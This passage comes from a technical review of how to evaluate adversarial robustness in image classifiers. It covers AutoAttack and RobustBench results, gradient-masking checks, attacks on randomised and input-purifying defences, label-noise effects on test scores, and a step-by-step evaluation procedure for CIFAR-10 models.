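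Newer attacks show the same pattern. MALT, by Melamed and colleagues (2024), has the lowest recorded scores for two models on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, 0.01 and 0.06 points below AutoAttack's. Talluri reports that margin decomposition beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models, but the count doesn't show by how much. In the test on 17 defences, even an ensemble built around margin decomposition never scored more than 0.40 points below AutoAttack. *SDM* (2026) presents another white-box attack as a more reliable test.

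### RobustBench in 2026

In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It is a very large network trained partly on 300 million synthetic images. The model from Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

The leaderboard lists each model's AutoAttack score and its best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest score that the maintainers have recorded from any valid attack. It ranks models by best-known robust accuracy. The two values are equal for 83 of the 99 models and differ by at most 0.13 points for another 11.

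RobustBench's AutoAttack and best-known accuracy columns can agree even if nobody has tried a stronger attack on the model. The best-known column also leaves out some published results. For one model, both columns list 60.97%, although Liu and colleagues had reduced its accuracy to 60.88%.

The remaining five models show what AutoAttack can miss. For three of them, researchers added a new component to a robust network, and the CIFAR-100 leaderboard has a similar case. MeanSparse removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. The neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. The table compares each model with the network it was based on.

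| Added component | AutoAttack, original network | AutoAttack, with component | Best known, with component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top CIFAR-10 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, each component seemed to add 1.0 to 4.7 points of robustness, but a better attack removed the whole gain in every case. If AutoAttack had been the only attack used, the first MeanSparse model would have led the leaderboard, ahead of the network it was built from.

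For the neural ODE model, the evaluators improved on AutoAttack by making adversarial examples on the original network, trying them on the modified one and pooling the results with AutoAttack's. For MeanSparse, they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces an operation that has no useful gradient, but only when computing gradients. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values, the gradient becomes zero. BPDA still rounds them when computing the model's answer, but computes the gradient as if rounding had left them unchanged. This gives the attack a usable direction while still testing the actual model.

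The fourth of the five is MixedNUTS, which combines several networks and loses only 0.37 points. The fifth is k-winners-take-all, whose output is discontinuous because each layer sets all but its k largest values to zero. Croce and colleagues lowered its accuracy from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% by running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one.

That case led to a warning in AutoAttack, which appears when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient-based attacks have finished. RobustBench flags k-winners-take-all and the neural ODE model as potentially unreliable, but none of the MeanSparse models. On strong models, Square Attack is normally several points weaker than the gradient-based attacks. If a component weakens those attacks by two or three points, Square Attack may still find too few examples that they missed to trigger the warning.

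Croce and colleagues also keep three kinds of model off the leaderboard:

- Models whose gradients are mostly zero need gradient-free attacks, which are weaker, or a BPDA replacement designed for the particular model.
- Models with random elements need a different definition of robust accuracy.
- Models that run an optimisation loop for each input make it very difficult or expensive to compute gradients through the loop.

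They would admit such models if somebody developed a reliable standard test for them. They would also replace AutoAttack if another attack without tunable settings consistently beat it on many models with a similar amount of compute.

### Defences that use randomness

Some defences add random noise to the image or the weights every time the model runs, which makes a single gradient unreliable. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which computes the gradient several times at the same image and averages the results:

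$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(x, y, r)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(x, y, r_i)$$

Here each $r_i$ is a fresh draw of the model's randomness. If the true gradient at one pixel is 0.01 and the noise adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, a single gradient has the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 25 gradients reduces the standard deviation to 0.01 and gives the right sign 84% of the time, but each step takes 25 times as much computation.

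Square Attack is a poor safeguard for randomised models. Croce and Hein adapted it to these models by averaging 20 runs of the model for each guess. On one network with a clean accuracy of 82.39%, accuracy was still 78.61% under the adapted attack, but only 48.81% under APGD with averaged cross-entropy gradients. Croce and colleagues point out that averaging gradients can also be insufficient.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model classifies a perturbed image correctly 90% of the time, a single-run test will usually count the image as robust. An attacker who can submit the same image ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

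### Defences that change the input

Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to the input image and has a generative model reconstruct a clean version, which is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that earlier evaluations had computed the gradients through the reconstruction incorrectly and tested only one reconstruction per image. When they corrected both faults, the measured robustness collapsed, even with a majority vote over several reconstructions.

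Simpler defences of this kind can also make parts of AutoAttack fail. Naseer and colleagues added uniform noise to every input of a network trained with feature scattering. FAB had reduced the network's accuracy to 40.84% before the noise was added, but with the noise, both FAB and Square Attack largely failed. Both attacks worked again when they used directions from a second network without the noise.

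They also attacked mixup inference, which blends the incoming image with others before classifying it. Their guided attack substantially lowered the defence's accuracy, even though they had not adapted the attack to the blending. The defence had apparently made its own gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples that an attacker could find using another network's gradients.

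### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, based on how that defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences. Almost all of the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still lowered the accuracy of all 13 defences, in most cases to that of a baseline model without the defence.

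They needed no new techniques. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that had broken some earlier defence without considering what was different about the new one. Tramèr and colleagues instead read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence might fail, and built the simplest attack that would test the guess. If the attack failed, they used what they learned to revise it. Several lessons recur:

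- The attack should include the whole defence, especially any processing of the image before classification, unless one component is clearly decisive.
- A higher loss should always mean a more successful attack. Otherwise even a perfect search can end at an image that the model classifies correctly, as in the earlier example with 40% cat and 35% dog.
- If a defence tries to detect adversarial examples, the attacker can choose a real picture of another class and make the network's internal features resemble those of that picture. The detector then sees features that look normal.
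- Adding a defence to adversarial training can lower robustness. This happens when the new component weakens the attack used in training, so the model never learns to resist strong attacks.

k-winners-take-all was one of the 13. Their attack left an adversarially trained version with 0.16% accuracy, according to a note on RobustBench. That was a different network from the one on the leaderboard, so the figure can't replace the 7.40% there, but it suggests that the defence has little robustness of its own.

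Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AutoAttack prevents badly chosen settings, but it can't identify which part of an unfamiliar defence to focus on. It is probably close to sufficient for a new way of training an ordinary network. A defence that adds a new component or a processing step at test time also needs an adaptive attack.

AutoAttack and adaptive attacks normally use one norm and one budget. Talluri cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues (2023) that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst kind of attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing. Robustness to changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value is therefore weak evidence of robustness to, for instance, a slight rotation.

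### Five signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a model may be masking its gradients. Each is a result that should not occur if the gradients are useful:

1. One-step attacks beat iterative attacks. An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, the later gradients must be leading it astray.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. A white-box attacker has all the information of a black-box attacker and the gradients as well. If ignoring the gradients works better, they are probably misleading.
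3. Attacks with no budget sometimes fail. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a cat with a picture of a dog, so a working attack should succeed every time.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. With 3,072 values to change, blind guessing should be far less efficient than following a useful gradient.
5. A larger budget does not help the attack. Every perturbation within 8/255 is also within 16/255, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget and normally falls.

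Gomes ran most of these checks on several CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives accuracy under each attack, with a budget of 8/255 unless otherwise noted. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points.

| Training | One step | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
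| One-step training at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

The network trained with PGD shows none of the signs, but the network trained with a one-step attack shows an obvious one. A black-box attack reduces its accuracy to 1%, while the white-box one-step attack leaves it at 77%.

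Gradient masking is harder to detect in a network trained normally except for gradient clipping, which limits the size of the weight updates. PGD beat both the one-step attack and SPSA, succeeded every time when the perturbation size was unlimited, and did better with a larger budget. The network therefore passed these checks, but its accuracy fell from 11.5% under PGD to zero under AutoAttack. Gomes detected the masking from an additional sign, a large gap between one-step attacks and stronger ones. However, an ordinary undefended network in the same study also had a large gap, of 43 points, so this sign doesn't distinguish masking from a simple lack of robustness.

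The results can also depend on how someone runs the checks. For adversarial interpolation, unbounded PGD failed on 4% of the images, whereas the version Ma and colleagues ran succeeded on all of them. For feature scattering, the only sign of a problem was that SPSA was half a point more effective than PGD, even though the model's accuracy under PGD was 28.5 points higher than under AutoAttack.

Researchers still use the signs as evidence for new defences. In June 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues argued that their method does not mask gradients because PGD-100 is stronger than PGD-20, larger budgets lower accuracy, and Square Attack is weaker than the white-box attacks. These results rule out severe masking, but a defence with merely poor gradients can also produce them.

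### A defence that passed the checklist

The clearest example is *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018), which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values, both in training and at test time. The network learns how much noise to add in each layer. Combined with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, noise in the weights raised a small network's accuracy under PGD from 39.14% to 45.94%.

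They checked all five signs and reported that the method passed. The one-step attack was weaker than PGD, leaving 54.48% accuracy, and transferred adversarial examples were weaker still. Accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. They didn't test random search separately, arguing that the sign didn't apply because PGD could already find adversarial examples. They also ran PGD for up to 100 steps, reasoning that more steps would eventually defeat a defence that relied on noisy gradients. Accuracy stopped falling at about 40 steps.

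Rakin and colleagues considered masking as an explanation and rejected it because of the checklist, but one of their own measurements was evidence for it. When they switched off the noise at test time, accuracy under PGD fell to 31.45%, well below the 39.14% of the network that had never had any noise. The trained weights on their own were thus less robust than those of the network without noise.

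Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested the method with averaged gradients. They used ten steps of PGD with five random starts on two networks, a ResNet-50 trained on 100 classes from ImageNet and a transformer called DeiT-S with all 1,000 classes. They averaged 25 gradients per step for the first and five for the second. These are the results for noise in the weights with one noise level per layer:

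| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

The noise seemed to help under ordinary PGD, but averaging the gradients in the attack showed that it did harm. Popovic and colleagues found the same reversal in all 16 of their comparisons with different kinds of noise. They did not repeat the whole checklist on these networks, and based their claim that the method passes it on the original CIFAR-10 results.

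The coin-toss example suggests why it passes. A gradient with the right sign 58% of the time still moves the image in a useful direction on average, so PGD beats a one-step attack and does better with a larger budget. Running PGD for longer doesn't average out the noise, because the budget limits how far each pixel value can move. Once a value reaches one end of its range, further steps in that direction have no effect, but a few wrong signs move it back. After dozens of steps, new steps mostly undo earlier ones.

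Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but warn that even this may not catch every case. Averaging would add nothing for a model without randomness, since every gradient in the average would be the same. Any one of the signs is good evidence of masking, but the absence of all of them is only weak evidence against it.

### What a stronger test costs

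AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and drops each image as soon as one of them succeeds, so robust images take up most of the computing time. For the model from Mądry and colleagues, given how many images survive each attack, AutoAttack needs roughly 80 times as much computation as PGD-20 on the same test set. This estimate assumes that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass and that each FAB-T iteration takes as long as a PGD step.

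Naseer and colleagues timed the attacks on a Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor. On a large CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack took 682.5 minutes, a faster version of it took 148.5 and their guided attack took 87. On CIFAR-100, the three attacks took about 43 hours, 10 hours and 88 minutes. The guided attack also needs a suitable second network, which may need to be trained first.

Researchers sometimes shorten AutoAttack instead. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses 40-step attacks and omits FAB, and its scores are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. This is a reasonable way to save computation when every model in a comparison gets the same shortened test. Comparing such a score with a leaderboard figure would be unfair, because some neighbouring entries differ by less than half a point.

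Some screening methods run no attack. Talluri describes a 2025 measure by Song and colleagues that is based on how well a network separates the classes in its internal features and is about 30 times faster than PGD. Its ranking of models had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's. At 0.81, ignoring ties, the two rankings would disagree on the order of about one pair of models in ten. Song and colleagues validated the measure only on convolutional networks, so it is better suited to choosing which models to test first than to replacing the test.

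PGD-20 is suitable for checks that researchers repeat many times, such as tracking robust accuracy after each epoch or finding errors in training code. A few hundred or a thousand held-out images are usually enough to show a trend if their labels are reliable. The main danger is that the model may start to mask gradients partway through training, as in the unstable TRADES runs. Running a stronger attack on a small sample every few epochs would reveal a large gap between the two robust accuracies with little extra computation.

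A low score from a fast attack can also be enough to disprove a robustness claim. If PGD-20 reduces a model's accuracy to 20%, a claim of 50% robust accuracy on the same images is false, whatever the AutoAttack result. AutoAttack is needed only when the faster attack leaves accuracy high.

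## How should a model trained on noisy labels be evaluated?

The safest way to evaluate a model trained on noisy labels is to attack that model directly, using test images with correct labels. The checkpoint should be selected using a separate set of correctly labelled images. A mistake in any of these choices can change the score by more than the gains usually reported for new training methods.

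### Noisy training labels, clean test labels

Most studies of label noise corrupt only the training labels. Noise in the test labels changes the score without changing the model, so a reader can't tell how much of a low score comes from the model and how much from the test set.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let ρ (rho) be the share of test labels that are wrong and R the robust accuracy on the correctly labelled images. A mislabelled image counts as robust only if the model gives the same wrong label for every perturbation within the budget. If q is the share of mislabelled images on which this happens, then

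$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = (1-\rho)R + \rho q$$

With 10% wrong labels, R = 0.5 and q = 0, the measured robust accuracy is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This is five percentage points lower than the model's robust accuracy on correctly labelled images.

If q is zero for every model, the noise multiplies all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. It still makes differences harder to detect, because with 40% wrong labels a five-point advantage shrinks to three points.

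The ranking of models can change when q differs between them. Suppose model A has R = 0.50 and q = 0, while model B has R = 0.48 and q = 0.25. If 10% of the test labels are wrong, A scores 45.0% and B scores 45.7%, although B is less robust. Such a reversal is most likely when the training and test labels contain the same systematic errors. For example, if some cats are labeled "deer" in both sets, a network that has learned this error is marked correct when it predicts "deer" for the mislabeled test cats.

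Correcting the labels would replace q with R′, the robust accuracy on the mislabeled images under their true labels. The noise therefore lowers the score by ρ(R′ − q). People tend to mislabel ambiguous images, on which R′ is probably low, so human errors should lower the score less than random flips do. If R′ were 0.2 in the first example, the corrected score would be 47%, two points above the measured score.

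### What an attack does with a wrong label

If a test photograph of a cat is labeled "dog" and the model predicts "cat", the image counts as an error before the attack begins. A simple PGD program still attacks the image, but tends to push it deeper into the cat region, as happened when Zhang and colleagues flipped labels in the inner step of training.

If the model answers "dog", the attack tries to change the answer to anything else, and "cat" is probably the easiest to reach. The attack then counts as successful, even though "cat" is the right answer. For both reasons, q will usually be small.

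Anyone who corrects test labels should do so before running the attack. If a researcher generates the attacked images with noisy labels and then scores them with the correct ones, the model will classify the mislabelled images about as accurately as unaltered ones. The score will be roughly (1 − ρ)R + ρA, where ρ is the fraction of mislabelled images, R is the robust accuracy with correct labels, and A is the clean accuracy. With ρ = 0.1, R = 0.5 and A = 0.84, the score is 53.4%, which overstates the model's robustness.

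### How clean are the CIFAR test sets?

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets. They used a model's predicted probabilities to flag suspicious labels, 275 in the CIFAR-10 test set and 2,235 in CIFAR-100's. Five crowd workers then examined each flagged image, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. This gave 54 errors in CIFAR-10 (0.54%) and 585 in CIFAR-100 (5.85%), out of 10,000 test images each. Both are lower bounds, since the workers saw only flagged images. Some of the "errors" are unclear pictures. A majority of workers agreed on the alternative class they were shown for only 18 of the 54 CIFAR-10 images.

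In *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025) later found similar numbers of wrong labels, 38 in the CIFAR-10 test set and 552 in CIFAR-100's. They combined the votes of four vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, with those of label-cleaning tools. They also found 1,325 and 6,083 images, respectively, for which at least one other label was plausible. These numbers depend on the thresholds they chose, and they think a second label in CIFAR-10 often reflects uncertainty about the image rather than a second object.

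An error rate of 0.54% would lower the score of a CIFAR-10 model with R = 0.5 and q = 0 by about a quarter of a point, to 49.73%. On CIFAR-100, errors would lower the score of a model with R = 0.45 by 2.6 points, to 42.4%. These losses matter little when comparing models on the same test set, provided that the models have similar values of q.

That condition may not always hold. Northcutt and colleagues found that most of the label errors were systematic and that larger models reproduced them more often. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models they tested, but a small change in the test data could. On CIFAR-10 with corrected labels, the small network VGG-11 would overtake the larger VGG-19 if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images rose by 5%. These results are for unperturbed images. Under attack, q can only be lower, which leaves less room for models to differ.

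### Choosing a checkpoint

Noisy validation labels can lead a researcher to choose the wrong checkpoint, just as noisy test labels can lead them to choose the wrong model. Suppose that 40% of both the training and the validation labels have pair flips. Early in training, a model has R = 0.47 and rarely repeats the wrong labels, so q = 0.02. Later, R has fallen to 0.42, but the model has learned the pattern of the flips and q has risen to 0.12. The early checkpoint scores 29.0% on the validation set and the late one 30.0%, so the researcher keeps the less robust model. Symmetric flips are less of a problem because they contain no pattern a model could learn and apply to new images.

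Clean labels don't help if the attack is misleading. Selecting by accuracy under CW-100 would have meant choosing the last checkpoint of NoiLIn's pair-flipping network, which was less robust than an earlier one.

Zhang and colleagues used their clean validation set to adjust the noise rate, but chose their best checkpoints on the test set. They used AutoAttack to choose the ResNet-18 checkpoints and, to save time, ten-step PGD for the Wide ResNets. The "best" scores for the two architectures are therefore defined slightly differently, and another Wide ResNet checkpoint may have done better under AutoAttack. This probably did little harm, because their main results use symmetric flipping, where the attacks' results broadly agreed.

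Choosing a checkpoint on the test set also inflates its score. With 10,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 0.5 points, so the highest score among many similar checkpoints tends to be partly luck. The inflation affects both the baseline and the new method, so it partly cancels when they are compared, but it is large enough to matter when they differ by a few tenths of a point.

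Choosing the right checkpoint matters less when robustness does not decline late in training. With a cyclic learning-rate schedule, NoiLIn's last checkpoint was also its best under AutoAttack, for both symmetric and pair label flipping.

### When the attacked score exceeds the clean score

A paper can report results for well-known attacks and still not measure robust accuracy. *rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) proposes a family of training losses that give less weight to examples whose labels the model assigns low probability. The paper tests these losses separately against label noise and against four attacks: FGSM, PGD, CW and DeepFool, which looks for a small change to the input that crosses the decision boundary.

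The paper's summary of the results for ordinary cross-entropy training gives accuracies of about 98% to 99% on attacked images and a clean accuracy of 65%. The 65% comes from the PGD experiment, where accuracy on attacked images was 99.49%. The table shows results on MNIST handwritten digits for this network and for the rSDNet version with the highest PGD score.

| Attack | Cross-entropy, clean | Cross-entropy, attacked | rSDNet, clean | rSDNet, attacked |
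|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.73% | 97.76% | 90.83% | 97.43% |
| PGD | 65.16% | 99.49% | 58.48% | 99.58% |
| CW | 98.15% | 98.15% | 97.93% | 97.93% |
| DeepFool | 97.31% | 98.33% | 96.64% | 98.12% |

Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the attacked scores that are higher than the clean scores can't be worst-case accuracy on the same images. The cross-entropy network in the PGD experiment misclassified the original but correctly classified the attacked version for at least 34% of the test images. Its true robust accuracy is at most 65.16%, and rSDNet's is at most 58.48%.

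The explanation lies in how Jana and Ghosh made the images:

1. They trained a small separate network, with one hidden layer of 64 units, on ordinary MNIST images.
2. They attacked that network to produce perturbed versions of the training and test images. For PGD, the budget was 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.
3. They trained each network in the comparison on the perturbed training images alone.
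4. They tested it on the original test images and on the perturbed ones from the same attack.

The white-box attacks targeted the small network, not the networks in the table. Those networks' scores on attacked images measure how well they recognise a kind of perturbation present in every training image. The perturbations may even have made the task easier. PGD uses the correct label to decide how to change each image, so the changes could contain a pattern that reveals the digit. A network that relied on this pattern would do well on perturbed images and badly on clean ones, as both networks did in the PGD experiment.

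The CW attack probably left the images unchanged, or almost unchanged. Clean and attacked accuracy are identical to four decimal places for every loss the paper tested. For eight of the twelve existing losses in the comparison, this accuracy also matches the result of a separate experiment that used only unaltered images.

A proper test would run each attack on the finished network, starting from the clean test images and using that network's own gradients. It would also include networks trained on wrong labels. Jana and Ghosh tested those networks only on unperturbed images, so their results can't show whether the new loss makes a network robust to wrong labels and adversarial attacks at once.

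### Which noise, and how much?

When researchers add artificial noise to a clean dataset, they know which labels are wrong. Northcutt and colleagues note that this also leaves the test set clean, but the added noise may not resemble real mistakes, while a naturally noisy dataset usually has noisy test labels too.

CIFAR-10N offers a partial solution by providing labels from human annotators for the CIFAR-10 training images, so researchers can train on real labelling mistakes and still use the ordinary test set. Its versions include "aggregate" (9.0% wrong labels), "random-1" (17.2%) and "worst" (40.2%).

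For other datasets, the noise rate may be unknown. It can be estimated by counting how often a model disagrees with its labels, but only early in training, before the model has memorised the errors. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit that still works afterwards. For each image, the audit computes how the loss would change the network's weights and keeps only the relative sizes of those changes. It then compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class. It flags the label if the image fits better when relabelled as the closest other class.

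The table shows estimates of the noise rate for 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, averaged over five runs.

| | Aggregate | Random-1 | Symmetric 20% | Worst | Symmetric 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate in the sample | 8.3% | 16.5% | 20.3% | 39.4% | 58.4% |
| Disagreement after 2 epochs | 9.1% | 17.7% | 22.0% | 39.5% | 61.0% |
| Disagreement after 40 epochs | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
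| Audit after 40 epochs | 4.5% | 11.8% | 19.4% | 28.9% | 54.8% |

After 40 epochs, the audit found nearly all of the symmetric noise but only about half to three quarters of the human noise. The errors it misses are mostly between easily confused classes, so its estimate is best read as a lower bound. This is also a reason not to evaluate a training method with symmetric flipping alone.

Li and colleagues tested the audit on pretrained networks that they fine-tuned without adversarial training. An adversarially trained network gets many correctly labelled images wrong, so its disagreement with the labels could greatly overstate the noise. Estimating the noise rate with an ordinary network trained on the same labels would be safer.

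### A procedure

The following steps would avoid the problems above for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 8/255:

1. **Describe the noise exactly.** Give its type and rate, which class replaces which, and whether the labels stay fixed or change every epoch. For symmetric noise, say whether a "flipped" label can stay the same by chance. If it can, a nominal rate of 40% with ten classes is really 36%. Test symmetric flips, pair flips and human labels.
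2. **Set aside clean validation and test images before adding noise.** If the test labels need correcting, correct them before the attack. On CIFAR, also report the score with the original labels, so that others can compare it with published results.
3. **Use several random seeds, preferably at least five.** Each seed should change both the initial weights and the choice of wrong labels, and every method should train on the same sets of labels. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.4. A gain of less than about 0.9 points could then easily be chance.
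4. **Report the best and last checkpoints.** Choose the best one on the validation images, with an attack that uses both the cross-entropy and the margin loss. Run every final test on that same checkpoint. If each attack has its own "best" epoch, the row of scores describes no single model.
5. **Give the full settings of each attack.** These include the loss, norm, budget, step size, number of steps, restarts, any cut-off κ and the number of test images. State which network supplied the gradients.
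6. **Run the standard version of AutoAttack and report its four parts separately.** Each part needs its own run on the whole test set, because the running totals from the usual sequence don't show how strong each attack is.
7. **Add a targeted margin attack.** Run it once for each of the nine wrong classes, and compare it with nine untargeted runs from different random starts.
8. **Investigate when CW and AutoAttack diverge.** Compare the gap with that of a standard network under the same code. In the NoiLIn experiments, most networks had gaps of 1.4 to 2.5 points at the last checkpoint, so a gap above about four points on a similar network would be suspicious.

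The investigation should begin with simple causes, such as different checkpoints, budgets or test images. After that, the separate scores from steps 6 and 7 help show whether CW was optimizing toward the wrong class or the model's gradients are unreliable in general, which is possible even if the model passes the usual checks for gradient masking. Whatever the cause, the reported score should be the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under every valid attack.

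The full procedure requires 60 AutoAttack evaluations, covering two training methods, three kinds of noise, five seeds and two checkpoints. Naseer and colleagues measured 682.5 minutes for one evaluation of a large CIFAR-10 network, so all 60 would take about 28 days on one graphics processor. A ResNet-18 would need much less time. For larger networks, it is reasonable to run AutoAttack on every seed for the main comparison and on one seed for each of the others, with the targeted margin attack on a fixed sample of 1,000 images. The standard error on such a sample is about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect a gap as large as the one from pair flipping but too large to rank two similar methods.
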